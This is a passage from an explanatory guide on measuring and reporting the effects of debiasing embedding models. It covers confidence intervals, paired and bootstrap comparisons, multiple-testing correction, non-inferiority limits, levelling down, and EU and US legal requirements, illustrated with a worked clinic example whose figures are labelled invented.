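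| Results on unrelated tasks | Debiasing damages other systems that use the same embeddings |
| Attacks on the embeddings of new people, overall and within each task label | A neural network recovers an attribute that a linear probe misses |
| An interval for every score and every change | A chance difference looks like an improvement |
| Which people's data served which purpose | The test repeats data that the eraser or the developer has already seen |
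| The rule for choosing the final model, and when the team fixed it | The team picked a rule that favours its own method |
| Every method, setting and training run tried | The published result is the luckiest of many |

A report should define even familiar measures. On COCO image search, Amazon reports 76.7% for its model Nova Multimodal Embeddings, and *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.9% for Google's model of that name. Amazon's figure is the average of Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10, while Google's is Recall@1 alone. When the Google team measured Recall@1 for both models, Nova scored 57.2%, so a reader who compared the two published figures would wrongly rank Nova higher.

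A report should state the embedding model's name and version, because an eraser works only on the kind of embeddings it was fitted on. It should also state the task instruction and vector size, which can vary within one model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* product page, for example, describes task instructions that adapt the embeddings to a purpose and an adjustable vector size.

The report should also include results on unrelated tasks, because changing a model for one purpose can make it worse at others. Shanbhogue and colleagues fine-tuned their model on training data from two video search benchmarks. Its nDCG@10 rose by 7.9 and 10.3 points on those benchmarks but fell by 0.6 points on a third benchmark, of cooking videos. Debiasing can have the same kind of side effect.

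### Why small groups give unreliable gaps

Suppose a clinic uses embeddings of skin photographs to flag patients who should see a specialist, and a developer removes skin tone from the embeddings. The test set includes 100 patients with darker skin who need a specialist. The model flags 66 of them before debiasing and 76 afterwards.

If a model finds a share p of n cases, the standard error of that share is

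√[p(1 − p) / n].

A result of 76 out of 100 has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 68% to 84%.

Here n is the number of patients who need a specialist, not the whole group. If 10 of 100 patients need one and the model finds 8 of them, its detection rate is 80%, but the formula gives an upper limit above 100%. Wilson's interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 49% to 94%.

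The uncertainty in a gap between two groups includes the sampling error from both. The test set also has 400 patients with lighter skin who need a specialist, and the debiased model flags 81% of them. That is 5 points higher than the rate for patients with darker skin, with an interval from −4 to 14 points. The model might therefore slightly favour patients with darker skin, or miss them much more often than patients with lighter skin.

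Chance also makes fair models look unfair, especially when a report gives only the largest gap. If a model truly finds 80% of cases in every group, tests with 100 cases in each of two groups will show a gap of 4.5 points on average. With ten such groups, the gap between the highest and the lowest will average about 12 points.

### An interval for the change

The interval for the patients with darker skin was 57% to 75% before debiasing and 68% to 84% afterwards. Both models were tested on the same 100 patients, so to judge whether the improvement could be chance, the report should compare the results patient by patient rather than rely on the overlap between these intervals.

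| | Flagged after | Missed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| Missed before | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Only the 14 patients whose result changed contribute to the difference. With 12 gained and 2 lost, the change is +10 points, and its standard error is

√[(0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10²) / 100] = 0.036.

The interval runs from +3 to +17 points. Treating the two results as if they came from different patients would give −3 to +23, which includes zero.

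The same happens in real data. A linear attack on the chest X-rays reached a conditional AUROC of 0.606 after LEACE (interval 0.572 to 0.634) and 0.624 after task-conditional LEACE (0.593 to 0.652). The two intervals mostly overlap, but He and colleagues could still show that the attack was slightly stronger after task-conditional LEACE, because the interval for the difference, 0.004 to 0.033, was entirely above zero.

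The report should give a separate interval for the change in the gap between groups. Among patients with lighter skin, the detection rate fell from 82% to 81%, because the debiased model missed 10 patients the original had detected and detected 6 the original had missed. The gap narrowed from 16 points to 5, a change of −11 points with an interval from −18 to −4. The report can state with some confidence that debiasing narrowed the gap, but not that debiasing closed it.

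To support a claim of "no worse", the team has to set a margin in advance and show that the interval excludes any harm that large. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because a small test can miss a large loss. With their strongest attack, He and colleagues found that the conditional AUROC was 0.004 lower after task-conditional LEACE than after LEACE (interval −0.021 to 0.014). They had already set a margin of 0.0785, based on the noise level of the attack, so they could rule out an increase of that size.

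### Resampling people instead of images

The formulas above assume one photograph per patient. Suppose each of the 100 patients sent in five, and the model flags either all of a patient's photographs or none. The 500 photographs then provide no more information about the detection rate than one per patient would. An analyst who treats them as independent will report a margin of 3.7 points instead of 8.4.

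In general, several images per person multiply the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of images per person and ρ is the correlation between the results for one person's images. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person. Even with a ρ of only 0.2, the variance is 4.8 times as large as the image count suggests, and the interval should be 2.2 times as wide.

The bootstrap handles this without an estimate of ρ, and it also works for measures such as AUROC that have no simple formula:

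1. List the people in the test set, each with all of their images.
2. Draw the same number of people at random from the list. The same person can come up more than once, and brings all of their images each time.
3. Compute the score of both models on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the differences and report the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

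He and his colleagues drew 1,000 samples of people this way and used the same samples for the original embeddings and every eraser. When they averaged over many CelebA attributes, they also resampled the attributes, because they wanted their conclusions to hold for other attributes. For search, an analyst should likewise resample queries.

The report should include the number of usable samples. He et al. excluded any sample in which a combination of label and attribute became too rare, which left only 356 of 1,000 for one measure. They disclosed this and checked whether it had distorted other results. They also point out that their intervals do not cover the variation from retraining the probes and attacks. To measure that variation, a team has to train several times from different starting points, and the report should include every run.

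### Correcting for many comparisons

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if debiasing had no effect. Many researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive across the whole set of comparisons to at most 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the analyst raises it to match. The skin example has four planned comparisons, so the multipliers are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

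| Change in | p-value | Multiply by | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | 0.0033 | 4 | 0.013 |
| Detection, darker skin | 0.013 | 3 | 0.039 |
| Detection, lighter skin | 0.454 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 |

The two improvements remain significant. If the team had made twelve comparisons and reported only these four, the correct multipliers for the top two rows would have been 12 and 11, and the second result would have had a corrected value of 0.14. Readers can check the multipliers only if the report lists every comparison.

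He and colleagues found no significant advantage for task-conditional LEACE across all the CelebA combinations because they corrected for twelve tests. The p-values for the four embedding models were 0.014 to 0.039 before the correction and 0.056 to 0.109 after it.

The number of bootstrap samples limits how small a p-value can be. With 1,000 samples, the minimum is 1/1,001. Correcting for 100 comparisons raises that minimum to 0.10, so no result could be significant. Teams with many comparisons need more samples, or they can name a few main comparisons in advance and label the rest as descriptive.

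### Separate data for each step

A developer needs separate groups of people for fitting the eraser, choosing its strength, training the attacks and reporting the results. If the eraser is tested on the same data it was fitted to, LEACE will pass a linear probe even if embeddings of new people still reveal the sensitive attribute. If photographs of one patient appear in both training and test data, a classifier can score well by recognising the patient.

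Choosing the debiasing strength on the test data is a less obvious mistake. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, the true gap is 10 points with every one of them, and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest of the 20 measured gaps will average about 2.5 points. A developer who reports that figure will appear to have removed three quarters of the gap, but the gap will still be 10 points on new patients. Settings tested on the same people share some of their error, which reduces the false improvement but doesn't eliminate it.

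When data are scarce, cross-validation lets each person be used for testing once. He et al. divided the people into five parts and tested on each part in turn. They used 80% of the remaining people to fit the eraser and train the task classifiers, and 20% to train the attacks, holding back a tenth of each set for choosing settings. They computed the AUROC separately in each round and averaged the five results, because scores from separately trained models may not be on the same scale.

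### What developers publish now

Two standard documents cover part of the list. A model card briefly describes a model's intended use, test results and limits, and a datasheet describes how a dataset was created and who is in it. Both can include group results and counts, but their usual headings do not cover a comparison before and after debiasing or an attack on the embeddings.

Han and colleagues propose a checklist for fairness results with five items:

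- the joint counts of label and group, and the size of each part of the data
- the measure, such as the share of true cases found
- whether the comparison uses scores, differences or ratios
- how the score combines groups, and why
- how it combines classes, and why

This makes clear what a fairness score means. The checklist leaves out uncertainty, how much information about the sensitive attribute remains, and the number of models tried. It also leaves out the rule for selecting the final model, although the same paper shows that which method ranks first can depend on it. Han and colleagues note that some earlier studies chose their final model by eye from the trade-off curve, a choice that others cannot reproduce.

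Debiasing papers usually report more about accuracy than about results for individual groups. The main tables of Lian and colleagues give accuracy and fairness gaps for every method, before and after debiasing. They do not give each group's detection rate, so where a gap narrowed, a reader cannot tell whether the worst-served group gained or the best-served group lost. The ± figures come from resampling the test data. Lian and colleagues call them variances, but they may be standard deviations. The tables give no intervals for the changes between before and after debiasing.

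The paper by He and colleagues comes closest to the full list. It reports joint counts, the role of each part of the data, intervals for changes and corrected p-values, and it has a section on flaws in the study's design. However, its subject is confidentiality, and it includes no tests on unrelated tasks.

Commercial providers publish much less about bias. Amazon's technical report and model card for Nova, released in October 2025, mentions a "fairness enhancement mechanism" and cites a paper on fair PCA. Amazon says its evaluations showed less bias with the mechanism in place, but it does not give bias figures before or after, name any groups, or state how the mechanism affected accuracy. It does report that shortening the embeddings from 3,072 numbers to 256 lowers the COCO score from 76.7% to 70.6%. A similar table for the fairness mechanism would answer a buyer's main question.

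A separate service card from Amazon's cloud division, AWS's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*, reports that image searches for "engineer" and "nurse" return a more balanced mix of genders than before, again without numbers. AWS advises customers to specify attributes in their queries. Earlier experiments found that erasing gender can worsen the results of such queries, so customers need a figure for accuracy on them. AWS also recommends that customers test the model on their own content. They can measure the gaps that remain, but they can't measure what the debiasing mechanism changed unless Amazon gives them embeddings made without it.

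The main text of *Gemini Embedding 2* has dozens of benchmark scores but no results by group and no margins of error. Shanbhogue and colleagues do not present the model as debiased, so readers should not expect a before-and-after comparison. But a developer who wants to debias it has to measure its baseline first.

### A sample report

Every number in this report on the skin photograph model is invented.

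| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Flag patients who should see a specialist |
| Target | Equal opportunity: the same share of true cases found in patients with darker and lighter skin |
| Model | Embedding model version 3.1, 768 numbers; LEACE at full strength; existing classifier, not retrained |
| Group labels | Skin tone as judged by two trained annotators; 31 patients left out because the annotators disagreed |
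| Data | 6,000 patients to fit the eraser, 2,000 to choose the version, 2,000 to train attacks, 2,100 to test; no patient in two sets |
| Joint counts, test set | Specialist needed by 100 of 500 patients with darker skin and 400 of 1,600 with lighter skin (β = 0.05) |
| Selection rule | Smallest gap among versions that lose at most 0.5 points of accuracy; fixed before fitting |
| Versions tried | 12: the unchanged model, LEACE and SPLINCE at five strengths each, and separate cut-offs; all results attached |
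| Uncertainty | 95% intervals from 10,000 resamples of patients, or of queries for search; Holm's correction for the four comparisons marked † |

| Measure | Before | After | Change (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found, darker skin † | 66% | 76% | +10 (3 to 17) |
| Cases found, lighter skin † | 82% | 81% | −1 (−3 to 1) |
| Gap in cases found † | 16 points | 5 points | −11 (−18 to −4) |
| False alarms, darker skin | 10% | 11% | +1.0 (−0.7 to 2.7) |
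| False alarms, lighter skin | 10% | 10% | 0.0 (−0.9 to 0.9) |
| Overall accuracy † | 87.3% | 87.4% | +0.1 (−0.7 to 0.9) |
| Recall@10, 1,000 neutral queries | 71.0% | 70.2% | −0.8 (−1.7 to 0.1) |
| Recall@10, 200 queries that name a skin tone | 64% | 55% | −9 (−14 to −4) |
| Unrelated task: naming the body part | 93.1% | 93.0% | −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.2) |
| Linear attack on skin tone, AUROC | 0.94 | 0.56 | −0.38 (−0.41 to −0.35) |
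| Neural network attack, AUROC | 0.97 | 0.91 | −0.06 (−0.08 to −0.04) |
| Neural network attack, specialist needed | 0.96 | 0.90 | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |
| Neural network attack, specialist not needed | 0.97 | 0.91 | −0.06 (−0.08 to −0.04) |

The debiased model has several known problems. The remaining gap could be as large as 14 points. Searches that name a skin tone have become clearly worse. A neural network can still identify skin tone from the embeddings, so the clinic should not share them as anonymised data. Only six of the patients who needed a specialist were under 18, too few to report a detection rate for children.

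## Deciding whether the debiased model is acceptable

In the sample report, the clinic's debiased model is better at detection for patients with darker skin but worse at searches that name a skin tone. To decide whether to use the model, the clinic should set limits before anyone sees the results.

### Two limits and a test

The largest tolerable loss of utility, L, is easier to choose when stated as a number of people. If 1,000 patients a year need a specialist, allowing the detection rate to fall by 2 percentage points means accepting up to 20 more missed patients a year. The clinic also needs G, the smallest gain in fairness that justifies maintaining an eraser and collecting sensitive labels. G should cover the worst-served group's results as well as the gap between groups, because the gap can narrow without helping anyone.

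A non-inferiority test applies L. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the standard one. The starting assumption is that the true loss is L or more, and the change passes only if the data contradict this. In practice, the analyst computes a 95% interval for the loss and compares it with L:

- If the whole interval is below L, the change passes.
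- If the whole interval is above L, the loss is too large.
- If the interval contains L, the question is still open, and the change has not passed.

A model whose true loss is L or more then has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing.

In the sample report, overall accuracy rose by 0.1 points, with an interval from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 0.9. The model passes if the largest allowed loss is 1 point but not if it is 0.5, because the interval includes losses of up to 0.7 points. The clinic used a 0.5-point rule to pick this version on validation data, but that rule does not determine whether the model is acceptable.

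Strict limits require large test sets. Suppose debiasing causes no true loss but changes the result for a share d of the cases. For an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about

n = 7.85 d / L²

cases. If 5% of results change, about 980 cases are enough for a limit of 2 points, but a limit of 0.5 points takes about 15,700. With only 200 true cases in a group, the strictest limit that a team could expect to meet is 4.4 points.

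The whole interval for the improvement should lie above G, the minimum required. Detection among patients with darker skin rose by 10 points, with an interval from 3 to 17, so the model passes if G is 2 points but not if it is 5.

### When the average hides one group's loss

Suppose a hospital debiases the embeddings it uses to detect collapsed lungs. It accepts a drop of at most 2 percentage points in the detection rate, overall and in each age group. These invented results are for 5,000 patients with collapsed lungs.

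| Patients | True cases | Newly missed | Newly found | Loss in points (interval) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 102 | 53 | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.5) | Yes |
| Aged 18 to 74 | 4,300 | 60 | 43 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | Yes |
| Aged 75 and over | 500 | 35 | 5 | 6.0 (3.6 to 8.4) | No |
| Under 18 | 200 | 7 | 5 | 1.0 (−2.4 to 4.4) | Unclear |

Patients aged 75 and over make up a tenth of the cases but account for 30 of the 49 additional misses. A hospital that looked only at the first row would not see this and would accept the model.

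Holm's correction is unnecessary here because the model has to pass every test. The correction guards against picking one lucky result out of many, but here each extra test makes acceptance harder. However, a harmless change will often fail the test in a small group. For children, the hospital could add cases from earlier years or agree beforehand on a wider limit with the doctors who treat them, but it should not count an unclear result as a pass.

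### Levelling down

Suppose a model identifies 90% of ill men and 80% of ill women. Lowering the men's rate to 80% closes the gap but helps no women. This is called levelling down, and it reduces the equal opportunity gap by as much as raising the women's rate to 90% would.

*OxEnsemble* (2025), a paper on classifying medical images with little data, warns that levelling down can be fatal for patients. It cites Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, who made the main argument against it in 2023. They object to defining fairness as a small gap with as little loss of accuracy as possible, because a method can meet that definition while making every group worse off. They argue that levelling down causes stigma and a loss of solidarity as well as material harm. They considered philosophical and legal justifications for it and concluded that researchers in the field do not do the measurement and analysis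 needed to support one. They propose to "level up" instead, by setting a minimum rate for every group. If the minimum were 85% in the example above, the men's results would already pass, and the developer would have to improve the women's.

#### Evidence from images and X-rays

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, compared fairness methods on 13 CelebA attributes. Every existing method they tested lowered accuracy for the worst-served group as well as for the best-served one. They explain this as follows:

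1. A large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so it makes almost no errors there in any group, and the gap on those images is close to zero.
2. The gap on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group.
3. A penalty on the training gap therefore has almost nothing to correct. It can still narrow the gap on new images by making the network worse, since a classifier that guesses at random treats all groups alike.

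This explanation fits large networks trained from images better than linear classifiers on frozen embeddings, which often make errors on their training data too.

Zietlow and colleagues got better results by generating extra training images for whichever group was doing worst. With four groups, defined by sex and the true label, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, a trade-off many people would accept. In a smaller experiment with two groups, the worst group's accuracy rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the equal opportunity gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected a model that was slightly more accurate for the worst group.

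The same pattern appears in medical imaging. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained models with three methods that penalise unequal error rates. A heavy penalty closed the gaps but lowered AUROC in every group. No method they tested did better for the worst-served group than balancing the groups in the training data. The size of these losses is uncertain because a program had extracted the main label, "no finding", from radiologists' reports, and it had an F1 of only 54% in an earlier check on the same collection.

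Removing demographic information can cause such losses directly. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out that ill patients in one group may be more severely ill, on average, than those in another. If the embeddings of ill patients must look alike in both groups, the model has to give the same embedding to some patients whose illness differs in severity. They conclude that hiding demographic attributes is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness in medical imaging.

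#### Reading the results for each group

Levelling down is easy to detect in a table of each group's results. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares 13 methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image datasets. One method could not run on one dataset, which leaves 90 comparisons. The counts below are for test data, with two groups in each dataset.

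| Change from the ordinary model | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both groups better | 29 |
| Worse-served group better, other group worse | 9 |
| Both groups worse | 39 |
| Worse-served group worse, other group better | 13 |

Some of these changes are small enough to be chance, but the worse-served group lost accuracy in 52 of the 90 comparisons. Only RandAugment, which randomly alters training images and was not built for fairness, improved both groups on all seven datasets in testing. Validation results were too optimistic for some methods. DFR, for example, improved both groups on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in testing.

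Tan and colleagues also tested SFID, which edits individual numbers in CLIP's embeddings. On CelebA, the task was to recognise wavy hair, and the groups were women and men. On UTKFace, the task was to recognise gender, and the groups were white people and everyone else.

| Dataset and model | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, CLIP | 67.4% | 83.4% | 16.0 |
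| CelebA, CLIP with SFID | 66.4% | 80.1% | 13.7 |
| UTKFace, CLIP | 95.9% | 97.8% | 1.9 |
| UTKFace, CLIP with SFID | 96.0% | 97.6% | 1.6 |

The gap narrowed on both datasets, but on CelebA both groups lost accuracy, which the last column alone does not show. On UTKFace, the worse-served group may have gained a little accuracy.

A model that flags everyone would meet any minimum rate, because it finds 100% of ill patients in every group, so the table should also include false alarms.

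#### When equality may justify a loss

Levelling down is an objection to egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself. Brown (2003) explains in *Giving Up Levelling Down* that egalitarians have to accept that levelling down makes things better in one respect, but can deny that it makes things better overall. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, see no improvement in any respect. Gustafsson (2020) writes in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that most egalitarians value people's welfare as well as equality, so they can weigh one against the other. But Gustafsson argues that, on one way of measuring inequality, the objection still leaves equality with very little weight.

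The debate also arises in health policy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Savulescu and Cameron supported locking down only the elderly, partly because they thought it wrong to level down by restricting everyone. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) argues that egalitarians have sound answers to that argument.

When debiasing embeddings makes results worse for one group, whether the loss is acceptable depends largely on whether another group gains from it. If a biased ranking gives men eight of ten interviews, correcting it gives some of those interviews to women. But missing a man's collapsed lung does not help a woman with the same illness. A loss can also be justified when it provides a benefit other than equality, such as confidentiality. In either case, the people who set the limits on acceptable loss should name the benefit in advance, and the report should show that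 it occurred.

### Who bears the errors

A 2-point loss is more serious in some applications than in others. In a photo search, two more users in a hundred might have to look past the first page, but they notice the problem at once and can search again. In medical diagnosis, a patient whose illness is missed may not find out until it is worse. The acceptable loss should therefore depend on how serious an error is, whether anyone is likely to catch it, and whether it can be corrected.

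Accuracy does not reflect these differences. In the sample report, the debiased model finds 6 more patients who need a specialist and raises 4 more false alarms, a net gain of 2 correct results among 2,100 patients. If the clinic considers one missed patient as bad as ten unnecessary appointments, the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 56 unnecessary appointments. This total does not show that the model finds 10 more patients with darker skin who need a specialist and 4 fewer with lighter skin.

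The decision-maker often bears only some of the harm from wrong decisions. A bad hire hurts the employer, while a wrong rejection mostly hurts the qualified applicant. An analyst can therefore value each outcome separately for the decision-maker and for the person affected, as Wilms and Heitz did in their simulation.

For these reasons, the people accountable for the consequences should set the limits, after consulting those the errors will affect. The developer can help by estimating what would be lost under each limit. At a hospital, this means involving clinicians and patients. For a photo library, the owner and a few regular users may be enough.

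### For and against a fixed threshold

Fixing the threshold before testing prevents a team from deciding after a disappointing result that the loss was acceptable. It also makes a non-inferiority test possible. Park and colleagues applied their limit of 0.5 points to each topic separately, so a gain on one topic could not offset a loss on another. Zietlow and colleagues recommend an absolute threshold, so that a model counts as safe to deploy only if the error rate in its worst-served group is low enough.

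The main objection to a fixed limit on accuracy loss is that no single number suits every application. A 2-point limit would accept a loss of 1.9 points and reject one of 2.1, although a test can rarely distinguish the two. A limit on the loss alone also doesn't account for how well the model performed before debiasing. A model that found only 55% of ill patients to begin with may lose just 1 point and still be unfit for use.

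Small losses can also add up over repeated updates. If a team accepts five updates in a row, each 0.5 points worse than the last, the final model is 2.5 points worse than the original. The team should therefore compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous version.

These objections apply to a universal threshold, not to one set for a particular use. The safest approach is to set both a maximum loss of accuracy and a minimum level of performance for every group. If a result narrowly misses a limit, the team can collect more data but should not move the limit.

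### What the law requires

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment tools and many medical devices, to make them appropriately accurate and to state their level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Providers must also examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against them.

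These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the Council gave final approval to amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the amendments keep the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

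Testing for bias requires labels for the sensitive attribute. EU data protection law has a list of restricted data that includes ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The AI Act of 2024 allows providers of high-risk systems to use restricted data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal extended this permission to other AI systems, so developers should check the amended text before relying on the permission.

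The Act does not specify a fairness measure, a maximum gap or an acceptable loss of accuracy. Technical standards may eventually help, since providers who follow them are presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

#### Disparate impact in the United States

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employment practice can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A case has three stages:

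1. The applicant shows that the practice disproportionately excludes a group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the employer's needs and that the employer refused to adopt it.

Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rule of thumb for the first stage. A selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.70. Cutting the men's rate to 26% raises the ratio to 0.81, so an employer can meet the guideline without raising the women's rate. The ratio also does not measure accuracy, and smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant.

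Wilms and Heitz propose the Pareto frontier as a benchmark for the third stage. If a model lies well below the frontier, some other rule would have served the employer as well with less inequality. But their frontier allows separate cut-offs for each group, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, so a better point on the graph is not always lawful. The statute also does not specify how long an employer must search for an alternative or how much accuracy it must give up.

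Federal enforcement has weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for recipients of federal funds. Neither step repealed Title VII, so applicants can still sue, and state laws may impose further duties. Agencies can revise the 1978 guidelines without Congress, so employers should check their current status.

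#### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

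The law sets no pass mark. It does not require the audit to cover age or disability, or to test whether the scores predict performance at work. A tool that scored applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but its ratios would be close to 1 in a large sample.

### A decision procedure

1. **Decide whether the system should exist.** If nobody can verify the label, as with a classifier that calls people criminals based on their faces, do not deploy it at all.
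2. **Decide whether the attribute needs to be removed.** If the aim is equal results, the fact that a probe can find the attribute is not a sufficient reason. If the aim is confidentiality, set a limit on what attacks may recover.
3. **Set the limits before testing.** Record L for each group and task, G for the worst-served group, and a minimum level of performance for every group.
4. **Check the minimum.** If neither the original nor the debiased model meets it, deploy neither, and collect more data on the groups that fall short.
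5. **Test the loss.** If any loss is clearly above L, reject the change. If the result is unclear, keep the existing system and test more people.
6. **Test the gain.** If the gap narrows but the worst-served group does not benefit, reject the change unless the record names another benefit that justifies it.
7. **Compare simpler methods.** If separate cut-offs, re-ranking or better training data meet the same limits with less loss, and the law permits them, use those instead.
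8. **Deploy with monitoring.** Obtain legal advice for each place of use, and repeat the tests when the model, the population or the law changes.

Suppose the clinic in the sample report had set G at 2 points and allowed losses of 1 point in overall accuracy, 2 points in any group's detection rate and 3 points in Recall@10 for either type of query. The model would pass on overall accuracy, on neutral queries and on the gain for patients with darker skin. It would fail on queries that name a skin tone, where Recall@10 drops by at least 4 points, so the clinic should keep the original embeddings for search.

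The result for referrals is unclear because detection among patients with lighter skin may have fallen by as much as 3 points. If the true loss is 1 point, the clinic would need about 3,100 lighter-skinned patients who need a specialist, instead of 400, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 2 points. Meanwhile, it can check whether separate cut-offs, which were among the 12 versions it tried, meet all the limits.

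The decision would change if the clinic required a detection rate of at least 80% in every group. Neither the original model (66%) nor the debiased one (76%) reaches that rate for patients with darker skin, so the clinic should then use neither for referrals, and its doctors should continue to examine the photographs themselves.
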